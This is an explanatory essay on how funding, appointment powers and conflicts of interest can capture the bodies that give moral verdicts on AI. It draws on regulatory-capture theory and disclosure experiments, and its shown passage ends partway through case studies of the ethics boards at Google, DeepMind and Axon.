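# Which institutions can give independent moral judgement on AI without being captured

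## What independence and capture mean for a moral judgement

A moral judgement on artificial intelligence (AI) is a public, reasoned verdict on whether someone ought to do, allow or stop something that involves AI. Popes, philosophers, professional associations, advisory panels and the companies that build AI systems all issue such verdicts. A legislator or hospital manager who receives one can rarely see how it was reached, so they have to decide whether it is the judge's own, or whether somebody with a stake in the answer paid for it, picked the judge or chose which facts the judge saw.

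Technical findings and legal rulings are not moral judgements. Engineers can measure how often a face-recognition system picks out the wrong person, and a court can rule that the police may lawfully use it, but neither settles whether the police ought to use it. Elster (2023), in *Policy-Development and Deference to Moral Experts*, illustrates the general point with school closures during the COVID-19 pandemic. Experts can estimate how far closures slow contagion and how much they harm children's mental health, but deciding whether to close schools also requires a view on how to weigh these effects against each other.

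Moral verdicts on AI also differ in what they are about. Some concern a particular use: in 2019 the ethics board of Axon, which makes police equipment, advised against putting face recognition on body cameras. Others concern how companies should behave. Pope Leo XIV's encyclical (a papal teaching letter) of May 2026, *Magnifica humanitas*, favours open intellectual property, so that power over AI does not collect in the hands of a tiny, very rich group, as Gregory Kaebnick summarises it in The Hastings Center's *If AI Replaced God, What Could We Demand of It?*

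Another question is which values a model should learn. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has said that ChatGPT should reflect a "weighted average" of humanity's moral view. That is itself a moral judgement, and it comes from someone with a large stake in the answer. Fauria (2026), in *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion*, reports the anthropologist Webb Keane's objection that a company that treats religion as a store of extractable principles risks favouring some traditions and distorting others. The last question is whether an AI system has moral standing, meaning that its own interests count. The encyclical's verdict that AI is not human only partly answers this, since animals are not human either and most people think cruelty to them is wrong.

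### Independence

A judge is independent when no party affected by the verdict can reward, punish or block the judge for reaching and publishing it. Independence is different from neutrality, though people often confuse the two. A campaigner against autonomous weapons who takes nothing from governments or arms makers is independent but not neutral. Some ethicists who advise hospitals think a consultant should not tell doctors or families what to do, because nobody is in a privileged position to decide between well-justified moral opinions. *The Notion of Neutrality in Clinical Ethics Consultation* describes the mediating role they prefer. A consultant in that role may be independent and never issue a moral judgement.

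An independent judge can have strong convictions. A bishop who has taught for thirty years that human life is sacred will bring that belief to military AI, and his conclusion will be roughly predictable. That doesn't count against his independence unless someone with a stake in military AI could have made him conclude otherwise. Independent judges can still be wrong, and a company's paid adviser may give the correct answer. But independence makes a verdict stronger evidence for a person who cannot check all the reasoning behind it.

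### Capture

Capture is a steady shift in a body's judgements towards the interests of a party it is meant to judge, whether or not anyone intends it. The idea comes from the study of government regulation. Its best-known source is George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in that paper. Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires regulation and has it run mainly for its own benefit. An industry can use the state's power to coerce, above all to keep out new competitors.

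Stigler tested the thesis on the truck weight limits that American states set in the early 1930s. Railroads lost the most business to trucks on short hauls, so he expected strict limits where rail hauls were short. He expected loose limits where farmers, a powerful lobby, owned many trucks. Data from 48 states fitted both expectations. States with better roads also allowed heavier loads, as they would have done if they cared only about their highways.

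In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss think this style of argument is too weak to show capture. They quote the economist Roger Noll's objection that all regulation moves money from some people to others, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. They say a diagnosis of capture should give an account of the public interest that is open to rebuttal, show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's, and show that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

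Carpenter and Moss set a strict test for capture, as their treatment of a famous letter shows. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president against seeking repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, the agency that supervised railroads. Olney wrote that the Commission "satisfies the popular clamor" for supervision while supervising almost nothing, and that it would favour the railroads more as it aged. Generations of scholars have quoted the letter as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss reply that it proves only that one observer with a stake in the matter predicted capture. The letter does explain why a company might prefer a compliant judge to none.

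For moral judgement, the definition of capture should not require intent. Carpenter and Moss set a high bar partly because people who allege capture so often go on to demand the abolition of the agency, and they accept that they will miss some real cases. Someone deciding how much weight to give a verdict has a smaller decision to make. If a panel drifts towards a company because its members have come to admire the engineers, the reader should discount the panel whether or not the company planned it. The definition should still require a shift, because one verdict that pleases a company is no evidence of capture, and a run of them may only mean that the company behaved well.

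Telling whether an institution's judgement has shifted requires a baseline, which is harder to find for moral bodies than for regulators. Carpenter suggests, in ProMarket, inferring the public interest from the statutes that a legislature has passed. A church or an academy usually has no statute, but it may have a charter, earlier teaching or a record of verdicts on other industries, and a reader can check whether its judgements on AI companies depart from them. Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call capture "strong" when it is so bad that the public would be better off with no regulation or a wholly new regime, and "weak" when regulation still does net good. They suspect that weak capture is fairly common. An academy that judges one donor too leniently may still judge the rest of the industry well.

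Capture can also be cultural, working through shared outlook, friendship or status, with no payment or threat. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, used the idea to explain why American regulators so often sided with banks before the crash of 2007–2008. He argued that regulators are more likely to adopt a position when it comes from someone they see as part of their own group, someone of higher status or someone in their social network. In 2010, he reports, an employee of a bank regulator said "No, I'm one of you" to a bank executive who had mistaken the employee for an official of the new consumer protection bureau.

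Kwak's evidence for the mechanism comes mostly from experiments. Swiss officers in training trusted members of their own randomly assigned platoon more than members of other platoons. People whom experimenters had labelled "stars", supposedly for their trivia quiz scores, received better offers in a bargaining game. These results show that membership and rank sway small choices under controlled conditions, but not that they decided any bank regulator's ruling. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), Kwak concedes that regulatory decisions always have more causes than are needed to explain them, and in 2013 he wrote that the hard part had been telling cultural capture from "plain old ideology". Carpenter and Moss want the same proof of intent and harm here as for any other form of capture. Kwak replies that guarding only against bribery leaves every other channel open. His view seems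 the better guide for a panel of ethicists invited to meet celebrated engineers, though a conviction that a panel member published before the first invitation is much less suspect than one that appeared afterwards.

An allegation of capture should name the captor, and a claim of independence should say whom the body is independent of. An AI company is the obvious suspect, but governments can also capture the bodies they appoint, and donors the ones they fund. Carpenter and Moss note that unions and activists, not only industry, can capture a regulator, and critics have accused the American Environmental Protection Agency of being captured by environmental groups. A body's own members may also capture it. Stigler wrote about occupations as well as industries, and a profession that rules on whether AI may do its members' work has an interest in the answer.

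### Conflict of interest

Detecting capture takes a series of verdicts, and a reader often has only one. But the reader can usually find out whether the judge has a conflict of interest, meaning a circumstance that creates a risk that a secondary interest, such as money or advancement, will sway a judgement. Thompson (2009), in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine*, insists that the conflict exists whether or not the judgement is swayed. Saying that a doctor with shares in a drug company has a conflict therefore describes her situation without judging her character.

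Thompson argues against investigating motives because doing so would seriously invade people's privacy and would usually fail, since decisions have several causes and even the people who make them do not fully know their own motives. Professionals sometimes argue that others should judge their decisions and ignore their finances. Thompson replies that many of the people affected cannot assess a decision, and those who can may be able to do so only after the damage is done. Rules focus on money because it is easier to measure than friendship or ambition, and Thompson says explicitly that it is not more corrupting.

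Thompson considers a conflict of interest worse when the secondary interest is large relative to the person's normal income or the institution's budget, when the relationship is long and close, when the person has wide discretion, when much depends on the outcome, and when nobody independent reviews it. A single lecture fee from an AI company therefore matters less than years on its advisory board. Thompson also observes that a researcher who follows conventional methods leaves little room for improper influence. Moral judgement has few such methods, so the same fee is more worrying when it goes to an ethicist than to a laboratory technician.

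### The argument for outside judges

The case for asking outsiders to judge AI companies has five premises, and they are not equally secure.

1. AI companies make moral choices. Two McGill University researchers, writing in Stuff in 2026, cite the traveller whom a border system flags, the mortgage application that an algorithm turns down and the neighbourhood that a weapon targets. Few people dispute this one.

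2. The companies' incentives can conflict with doing right. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, granted this in remarks that Anthropic published in May 2026, when he called for moral voices outside those incentives.

3. Sincerity does not remove the problem. The McGill researchers found that many developers do question the morality of their work, under pressures that push the question to the margins. Even where a company judges itself honestly, outsiders cannot tell an honest acquittal from a convenient one.

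4. Some people outside the companies can judge competently. This is open to doubt, because outsiders know less about the systems, and because many philosophers deny that anyone is a moral expert.

5. Outside verdicts can change what happens. The McGill researchers are sceptical: they say that public consultations rarely shift real decisions, and they want a regulator that can refuse an AI system as it can refuse a drug, applying moral standards that ordinary people set. But a regulator with that power still needs good moral arguments about where to draw the line, so outside judges would have work to do under their scheme as well.

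If all five hold, outsiders should judge. But if a company selects those outsiders, its incentives still influence the judgement. Anja Kaspersen and Kobi Leins describe this as a question of "who decides who decides" in Carnegie Council's *Who Decides Who Decides What Conversations Are Allowed About Artificial Intelligence?* (2022). They cite the AI researcher Meredith Whittaker's argument that large technology companies dominate both academic work on AI and the panels that advise governments.

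### Whether anyone is a moral expert

In *Moral Experts*, Peter Singer (1972) disputed the view, then common among leading philosophers, that moral experts do not exist. Some of them, such as Gilbert Ryle, held that telling right from wrong is a matter of caring, which needs no expertise. Singer answered that caring does not tell people what to do when honesty and charity conflict, as when a wealthy man overpays them and they could send the money to famine relief. Working that out takes facts, time, practice with moral arguments and guarding against one's own bias. In his example, a person deciding whether to eat meat should find out how farmers treat animals and allow for their own wish to keep eating it. Someone with the training and the time should reach sound conclusions more often than someone with neither.

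David Archard argues that even a fully developed moral theory rests in the end on common-sense morality, the basic precepts that ordinary people already know and live by. In his view, philosophers may develop those precepts further than others do, but they have no private source of moral knowledge, and respect for autonomy and democracy should make them unwilling to have the public defer to them. He rejects several more familiar grounds for scepticism about philosophers' moral expertise, including the fact that they disagree with one another. *Moral Philosophers Are Moral Experts!* (Gordon 2014) rejects the argument from common-sense morality. The question is whether skill in developing shared precepts amounts to moral expertise. Archard's premise is a much stronger objection to a philosopher who announces the answer than to one who shows that a precept everybody accepts has a consequence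 nobody had noticed.

Mintz-Woo (2025) defends that second role in *How moral philosophers can help society*. He defines a strong moral expert as someone who knows the correct moral theory and can work out what follows from it. A weak moral expert knows several theories that philosophers take to be possibly correct and can reliably work out what follows from each. He claims only weak expertise for philosophers, since nobody has a reliable way to tell which group of people holds the correct theory. Similarly, the philosophers interviewed for *Philosophers in research ethics committees* did not regard themselves as ethics experts, though they thought their background gave them something to contribute.

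Elster's difficulty bears most directly on independence. A person can choose between two weather forecasters by comparing their past forecasts with the weather. Moral judges can't be checked this way, because no event shows that a moral verdict was correct. Among the evidence that remains, Elster lists skill in argument and the judge's interests and biases. The objection that nobody is a moral expert is therefore a reason to look harder at who pays outside judges, rather than a reason to ignore them.

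The importance of a judge's independence also depends on how people use the verdict. Elster distinguishes weighing an expert's arguments from deferring to the expert. A reader who weighs the arguments can benefit even from a judge with a conflict of interest, if the judge has not left out an inconvenient fact or question, but a reader who defers has no protection against that conflict.

### Five kinds of judge, four checks

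Five kinds of institution regularly claim to judge AI from outside the AI companies. Churches and other religious bodies speak from traditions much older than the industry, to members who may share their premises. Academies and universities employ many of the people who understand the subject, and some of these institutions take the industry's money. Professional bodies, such as associations of doctors or engineers, write codes of conduct for their members. Philanthropic foundations spend a donor's wealth and judge largely by choosing what to fund. International organisations speak for their member governments.

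Four checks apply to all of them:

- Money: who pays, what share of the body's income that is, and whether the payer picks the projects.
- Appointment and dissolution: who chooses the members, and who can remove them or close the body down.
- Expertise and access: what the members know, and whether they depend on an AI company for permission to see models, data, staff or plans that the public cannot see.
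- A record of judgements against interest: whether the body has ever published a verdict that cost it, or those it depends on, something they value.

Money, appointment and access are part of a judge's circumstances, so they indicate risk in Thompson's sense. A record of verdicts that a body gave against its own interests is evidence of conduct and is harder to fake, but it shows independence only from the party that the body offended. A church that has condemned its own government has shown that it can stand up to that government, but it has yet to show that it can stand up to the donor who paid for its conference on AI.

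## Who pays: tracing the money behind a judgement

Funding is the easiest of the four things to check, because it leaves records. Most churches, universities and charities publish accounts, and readers can ask the others for theirs. Readers will seldom learn what a donor hoped for when paying for a church's conference on AI. The main question is how much the body would lose, and how soon, if it published a verdict that one of its funders hated.

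### The funding check

1. List everyone who pays. Grants and donations belong on the list, and so do free computing, paid travel and staff on loan. Then look one step behind each payer. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, reported that a United Nations panel on AI had close ties to donors who had financed companies it had assessed. A list of direct payers would miss a link like that. It would also miss the origin of a grant from a foundation whose wealth comes from AI, such as the OpenAI Foundation, whose assets The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) puts at roughly $130 billion.

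2. Work out each payer's share of income, counting companies under one owner as one payer. A gift of £50,000 is trivial to a large university and may be half the budget of a two-person institute.

3. Separate core funding, which the body may spend as it chooses, from earmarked funding, which goes to a project the funder picked. An employee of Partnership on AI, a non-profit that takes money from companies and foundations, explains its rule in *Regulating Reality* (2025): its main corporate money always comes as general operating support, so that companies cannot steer its agenda or particular programmes. The rule stops a company choosing the projects. It doesn't stop the company leaving, and since core money usually pays the rent and the salaries, its loss can do more damage than the loss of a project grant.

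4. Find the renewal dates and the reserves. A company that decides every January whether to renew has some hold over what the body publishes each autumn, while one that has signed for five years has little until the fifth. Dividing the reserves by the yearly loss shows how long the body could carry on without the funder. Only reserves that the body is free to spend should count.

5. Ask who would replace a lost funder. The answer changes with the times. According to *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026), many corporate funders of campaigning and watchdog groups cut back or cut ties in 2025, just as large American foundations came under political pressure and the government reduced its own support. A group that lost a corporate grant that year was looking for a new funder alongside many others.

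6. Look for investments and personal fees. A university may hold shares in AI companies through its endowment, and a panel member may have a consultancy that never passes through the panel's accounts. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) examines an article on AI policy by seventeen authors and counts five with ties to for-profit companies that the article did not disclose. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had co-founded AI businesses. An audit of the universities that employed them would not necessarily have turned up any of this.

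### Two budgets

Suppose two institutes judge the ethics of AI. Each has an income of £4m a year, spends all of it on that work, and holds £1m in free reserves. Each gets £1.8m of its income from AI companies, so both annual reports could say "45% of our income comes from industry." But the first institute gets the whole £1.8m from one company, which renews its funding each year, while the second gets £0.2m from each of nine companies.

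| | One company | Nine companies |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if one company withdraws | £1.8m (45% of income) | £0.2m (5% of income) |
| How long the reserves cover that loss | Under 7 months | 5 years |
| Loss if three withdraw | Does not apply | £0.6m (15% of income) |
| How long the reserves cover that loss | Does not apply | 20 months |
| Loss if every AI company withdraws | £1.8m (45% of income) | £1.8m (45% of income) |

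If the funder withdrew, the director of the first institute would have to start dismissing people within weeks, because seven months is hardly long enough to find a new funder of that size. The director of the second could lose a company's funding, complain about it publicly and take time to replace it.

That holds only while the companies act separately, which depends on the verdict. If the second institute concludes that one company's chatbot is unfit for children, it offends that company and may please the other eight. If it concludes that nobody should train more powerful models until governments can inspect them, it may offend all nine, and if they all stop paying, its reserves will run out in seven months, just as the first institute's would. So the useful figure for each verdict is the combined share of funding from the companies it would hurt. Rivalry among the nine can distort judgement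 too. If eight keep their models closed and one gives its models away, the institute has a financial reason to find open release irresponsible.

The arithmetic also measures only a funder's power to punish. The single company in the first case may be scrupulous, or may think that headlines about a withdrawal would hurt it more than the criticism did. The director still has to plan for the possible loss of funding, and may soften a report that the company would have accepted without complaint.

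### How money bends judgement without an order

The most familiar effect of funding is that staff soften a report in advance, without being told to. This is also the hardest effect to document. A programme manager might drop a workshop on a funder's military contracts because the grant is due for renewal, or give the topic to a junior colleague who never finishes. An unwritten report leaves no trace, so the evidence is mostly anecdotal. A reader can still compare a body's publications with the controversies its funders were involved in and look for gaps.

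Funders can shift a debate without getting any researcher to soften their conclusions. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes a process called industrial selection, in which a company funds researchers whose views and methods already suit it, without interfering in their work. Of ten philosophers, for example, five might think that AI companions help lonely people and five that they harm them. If a company funded the first five, they would hire assistants, publish more, win chairs and eventually decide which papers journals accept. Ten years later the field would lean towards the company, though no philosopher had changed their mind or written anything insincere. The paper gives a real case from heart medicine, where drug companies funded scientists whose methods tended to show that drugs for irregular heartbeat were safe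 and effective, and the money helped many of those scientists become prominent.

Funding can affect which experts are heard without changing what any of them believes. A panel member who defended AI companions before any company offered money did not adopt that view for pay. But the member may be on the panel because of that view, and people who held the opposite view may have left the field because they couldn't find a salary. A long record is therefore reassuring when a reader relies on a single thinker, but a reader who relies on "what most experts think" should ask who paid most of those experts.

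Funding also affects which questions researchers study. Bak-Coleman and colleagues use the term "industrial distraction" for a company funding sound research into other causes of a harm to which its product contributes. Coca-Cola, for example, has funded extensive research on sedentary lifestyles and obesity. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a study of projects sponsored by the food industry, of which 40% concerned lack of physical activity and 10% concerned eating highly processed food. Each project may be sound, since exercise does matter to health. In AI ethics, the equivalent would be plentiful grants for studying how a chatbot should speak to a bereaved user and none for studying whether a company should sell simulations of the dead.

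### The measured case: medical research

Medicine has the best measurements of how a sponsor's money affects research, because thousands of trials address comparable questions and most disclose who paid. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and four colleagues pooled this evidence in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, published by Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. They included 75 papers, each comparing industry-sponsored drug or device studies with studies that had other sponsors. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

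The reviewers expressed each comparison as a risk ratio, which is the proportion of industry studies with a given feature divided by the proportion of other studies with it. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Feature compared | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on efficacy favour the sponsor's product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Conclusions favour the sponsor's product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
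| Results and conclusions agree | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

If 50 in every 100 independent studies reached a favourable conclusion, a ratio of 1.34 would mean that 67 in every 100 sponsored studies did. The reviewers rated the evidence on efficacy results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. They had only four papers on harms, and the interval, from 0.64 to 2.93, is too wide to show whether sponsored and independent studies differed.

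The sponsored studies did as well as the others on most standard measures of method and better on blinding, which means keeping patients or doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. Lundh and colleagues concluded that standard checks on the risk of bias cannot explain the difference. The choice of question may explain part of it. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* also cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared the company's drug with a placebo, with another of its own products or with a different dose of the same drug. Even a flawless trial of that kind cannot show whether a rival's drug works better. Companies may also sponsor trials of the drugs they have most reason to believe in.

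Two of these findings carry over to moral judgement. Careful methods do not rule out a sponsor's influence, so a sponsor may still have influenced a well-argued, well-referenced ethics report. The gap between results and conclusions also matters, because researchers decide in their conclusions what the facts amount to, and moral judgement consists largely of that step. Readers of a trial can compare its summary with the numbers, but readers of an ethics report often have nothing independent to compare its conclusions with.

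The ratios do not carry over to moral judgement, because nobody can sort moral verdicts into thousands of comparable pairs. It would be wrong to say that company money makes an ethicist a third more likely to approve of the company. The link between payer and subject was also unusually close in the sponsored trials, because the company made the product under test and sometimes ran the study itself. That resembles a company commissioning an ethics review of its own model much more than it resembles a general grant to a theology faculty.

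### Ties that nobody mentions

The medical comparisons work only because trials name their sponsors, which research on technology companies often does not do. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) checked 295 papers on social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals against public records. It counted a tie if any author had received funding from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, worked there, or collaborated with the company's staff within the three to five years covered by the journals' own rules. It found ties in 49% of the papers, though only 20% mentioned any link in the text. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie.

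The most common tie was past collaboration, which is weaker than a salary, so finding ties in half the papers does not mean that companies paid for half of them. But the count probably misses other ties. When the researchers compared journal editors' CVs with the public records, the records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. A search of public records also misses most unrestricted gifts, shares and consulting fees. About a third of the academic editors had ties themselves, and the published papers disclosed none of them.

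Papers with industry ties also differed in topic. They were over-represented in work on why users share misinformation and scarce in work on how platforms behave. Industrial distraction would produce this pattern, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they cannot tell whether companies changed researchers' interests or backed people who already had those interests. A tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the support.

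Estimates of industry's ties to AI research vary with what the researchers counted. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, found industry funding acknowledged in about 10% of papers at ten leading AI conferences from 2018 to 2022. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, looked at authors' employers and found that 28% of language-processing papers overall, and more than a third in 2024, had an author from industry. An earlier survey, the Grey Hoodie study, counted authors' financial ties of any date and reached 59% for papers on AI's ethical and social effects.

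These are mostly scientific papers, so they affect moral judgement indirectly. A synod or medical association with no AI funding still has to learn from others what AI does to people, and may rely on research whose sponsors it cannot identify.

### Whether disclosure is a remedy

The usual remedy is to make people declare their interests. Bosten and Kleinberg note that the main association for language-processing research does not require even that, and propose a checkbox. A declaration helps anyone carrying out the funding check, but experiments suggest that it can leave a person who simply takes the advice worse off.

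*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports an experiment in which students guessed the value of jars of coins. Cain's doctoral dissertation, which has the same main title, gives the full figures. The 147 students were either estimators or advisers. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. Advisers examined it closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value. Estimators always earned more for accuracy. Some advisers earned more when their estimator was accurate, while others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. In half of the cases where advisers gained from high guesses, a note in large type under the suggestion told the estimator about this incentive.

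The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers whose interests matched the estimator's suggested $16.48. Advisers with a hidden conflict suggested $20.16, and those with a disclosed conflict suggested $24.16. Estimators who were told about the conflict discounted the advice more, but by less than the advisers had added. Their average error was $6.69, compared with $5.14 for estimators who were not told.

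The design had a weakness, since the students tended to undervalue the jars and inflated advice sometimes pushed them nearer the truth. In a second experiment, Cain and the same collaborators asked 261 people about the sale prices of four houses near their university, gave them much better information and had advisers write out the disclosure by hand. Advisers with a hidden conflict suggested prices about $31,000 above their own private estimates. When they disclosed the conflict, the gap was about $52,000. Estimators were again more sceptical when warned, but not sceptical enough, and earned $0.87 a house, against $1.37 without the warning.

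The researchers offer two explanations. Advisers who expect the listener to discount their advice may exaggerate to compensate, and advisers who have given a warning may feel entitled to look after themselves. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) later examined both in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*.

Other experimenters have found that disclosure reduces bias. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that advisers who gave biased advice in those experiments were demonstrably lying, and the listener could often see it or punish it. Doctors with drug-company ties usually believe what they tell patients, so nobody can catch them lying. The same goes for ethicists, whose verdicts nobody can check against a known answer. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure could increase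 or reduce bias, depending on whether advisers took the norm of their setting to be "clients first" or "self-interests first". A body with a strong tradition of public service may therefore respond to disclosure better than the students in the jar experiment did.

Disclosure works best on people who can still turn the money down. In *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014), advisers chose between a payment scheme that gave them a conflict of interest and one that did not. 63% took the conflict when it would stay hidden from the person they were advising, but only 33% did when they knew it would be disclosed, and the people they advised then made more accurate estimates. Most of those who refused gave ethical reasons. This favours requiring a body that judges AI to publish every gift when it accepts it, and a reader can also ask whether the body has ever refused one. But the advisers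 in the experiment were giving up only a few dollars. The institute with nine funders could turn down a tenth funder almost as easily, while the institute with one would have to turn down 45% of its income.

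## Who appoints and who can dissolve: technology companies' ethics boards

A company can influence a panel's verdicts without funding it if the company picks the members, decides what they discuss and can close the panel at will. Since the mid-2010s, technology companies have been setting up ethics boards to advise on the ethics of their own products. Several of these boards ended in public arguments that revealed who had held which powers.

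### Six points of control

A panel's charter or terms of reference should answer six questions. If the terms are unpublished, the company can change them without anyone outside noticing.

1. Who chooses the members? Replacements and renewals count as much as the first appointments. A member whose seat comes up for renewal every year has a reason to stay on good terms with whoever renews it.

2. Who sets the agenda? A panel that may only answer the company's questions will never reach the ones that the company would rather leave alone.

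3. Which decisions must come to the panel, and when? A panel may be free to discuss anything and still learn of a product from the newspapers. Look for a rule that names the kinds of decision and the stage at which the panel must see them.

4. May the panel publish? Check whether it needs permission, how much notice it must give, and whether members have signed confidentiality terms like those that outside testers of AI models sign. Check too whether members may speak after they leave.

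5. Does the advice bind the company? It seldom does. A weaker but useful rule obliges the company to answer each recommendation in public by a deadline.

6. Who can close the panel? A company can abolish it, let the members' terms run out, or move the product to a part of the business that the panel does not cover.

A company's power to close its ethics board can defeat every other protection of the board's independence, and governments have the same power over the bioethics panels they appoint. Closing a panel draws unwelcome attention, because journalists report it and former members may talk. It draws much less if the members are not free to publish.

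### Google's council: nine days

In March 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC) of eight outsiders to advise it on the ethics of AI. It did so partly because its staff had protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse images with AI, which could have made drone strikes more accurate. After the protests Google said it would not renew the contract and published AI principles.

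One of the eight was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. On 1 April a group of employees published an open letter calling for her removal, and more than 2,000 employees signed it. Kowitt (2019), in *Google Workers Want Heritage Foundation President with 'Anti-LGBTQ' Views Off A.I. Council*, reported that the letter cited her tweets, including her opposition to a bill that would ban discrimination based on sexual orientation and gender identity. On 31 March another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, had declined his seat, writing that he did not believe this was "the right forum". Google closed the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and before it had met.

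Google may have been avoiding scrutiny. It could have replaced one member or asked the others what to do, but it chose to dissolve the council. It probably did not value outside advice very much if it gave it up after a week of bad publicity.

The other reading is that the council lacked legitimacy, meaning that the people its advice would affect had no good reason to accept it as a judge. Google had picked all eight members itself. Liz Fong-Jones, a former employee who signed the letter, told Kowitt that staff had been asking the company to include marginalised people and employees in its discussions of AI, and that the company had done the opposite. With one member already gone and thousands of employees opposed to another, the council would have struggled to persuade anyone.

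The second reading fits the timing better, since the council had not yet issued a verdict that Google might have wanted to suppress. But both readings could be true, and both problems came from Google's sole control of the membership. If an outside body had chosen the members using published criteria, Google could have referred the complaint about James to that body and kept the council open.

The objections in the letter concerned James's views and whose interests the council would serve, and a perfectly independent panel can face the same objections. Any future member can also see from the episode that a staff campaign could end the whole panel, so employees belong on the list of parties who might be able to punish a judge.

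### DeepMind Health: good terms and a weak foundation

DeepMind, a London AI company that Google bought in 2014, started a health unit in February 2016. Its main product was Streams, an app that alerted hospital staff to signs of acute kidney injury. The unit worked with patient records from the Royal Free, a London hospital trust in the National Health Service (NHS), and set up an Independent Review Panel to scrutinise its work.

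DeepMind chose the reviewers, and Suleyman and King (2017) explained in *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health* that it had wanted people "who could be angry and critical". It then gave them a good deal of freedom. According to the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018), members signed no confidentiality agreements, set their own brief, and hired outside experts of their choice at DeepMind's expense. The company required only that they publish an annual report. Members were unpaid, and the panel spent £59,315 in its first year against a budget of £50,000, according to Digital Health's *DeepMind Health told to change its public perception*.

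The reviewers used this freedom to commission a legal opinion on the Royal Free agreement, a security audit that found minor weaknesses, and two studies of how nurses and doctors used the app. The legal opinion concluded that DeepMind had only processed the data on the hospital's behalf, which put the main legal responsibility on the hospital. This conclusion favoured the company that was paying, but the Information Commissioner, the British data protection regulator, reached it independently and ruled in July 2017 that the hospital had broken data protection law.

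In their second report, in June 2018, the reviewers set out twelve principles for judging DeepMind Health and criticised it for still not explaining how it meant to make money. They also criticised it for paying its patient advisers in shop vouchers rather than cash, which they thought was hardest on the poorest.

Under new rules described in the same report, reviewers would serve one-year terms, normally for up to three years, and receive £6,157 a year. The chair and a company representative would nominate new reviewers, but DeepMind's head of applied AI would make the final decision. The reviewers also agreed to give the company at least five working days' notice before publishing anything outside the annual report. This did little harm, because the company could use the notice to prepare a reply but not to block publication. Giving the company the final say over new members was a more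 serious concession, because over a few years it could have replaced the whole panel with people it preferred.

The panel did not last long enough for that to matter. In their June report, the reviewers had asked how far DeepMind Health could protect itself if Alphabet, Google's parent company, told it to break a promise. They recommended that it find ways to make its public commitments survive a change of leadership or a decision by its owners. King (2018), in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, thanked them for "holding us to account" and listed what the company would do next, but did not mention Alphabet.

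Five months later, on 13 November, DeepMind announced that its health unit would move to Google. Research Professional News reported that the move ended the panel only months after three new reviewers were appointed. According to BIIA's *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data*, the company explained that the panel had been a governance structure for DeepMind Health as a British entity, and the unit was now becoming part of a global one.

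The reorganisation may not have been the only reason the panel closed. Techzine, summarising a Wall Street Journal investigation, reported that the panel and DeepMind had also disagreed about access to information on research and products, whether recommendations should bind the company, and how far DeepMind could remain independent of Google. This seems inconsistent with the panel's published praise for its "broad access". The reviewers may have seen enough of Streams but too little of the business plans, which their report described as unsettled. The reorganisation would have closed the panel even if relations had been excellent, because the panel belonged to a business unit that its owner could move.

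### Axon: advice that worked until it didn't

Axon makes Taser stun guns and most of the body cameras that American police wear. Its AI Ethics Board, made up of academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials, influenced the company for about four years. In 2019 the board advised against face recognition on body cameras, and Axon kept the technology out of its products. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) also credits the board with getting Axon to withdraw a tool for collecting data from social media and to support laws on number-plate readers. Axon rejected other advice, and the members knew when they joined that they could only advise.

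Axon's ethics board spent more than a year on a proposal for drones armed with Tasers. Axon wanted a small pilot in which police would use a drone only where it might save an officer from having to fire a gun. In the spring of 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against the pilot. Its members thought Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also worked out what controls a responsible pilot would need and began a public report.

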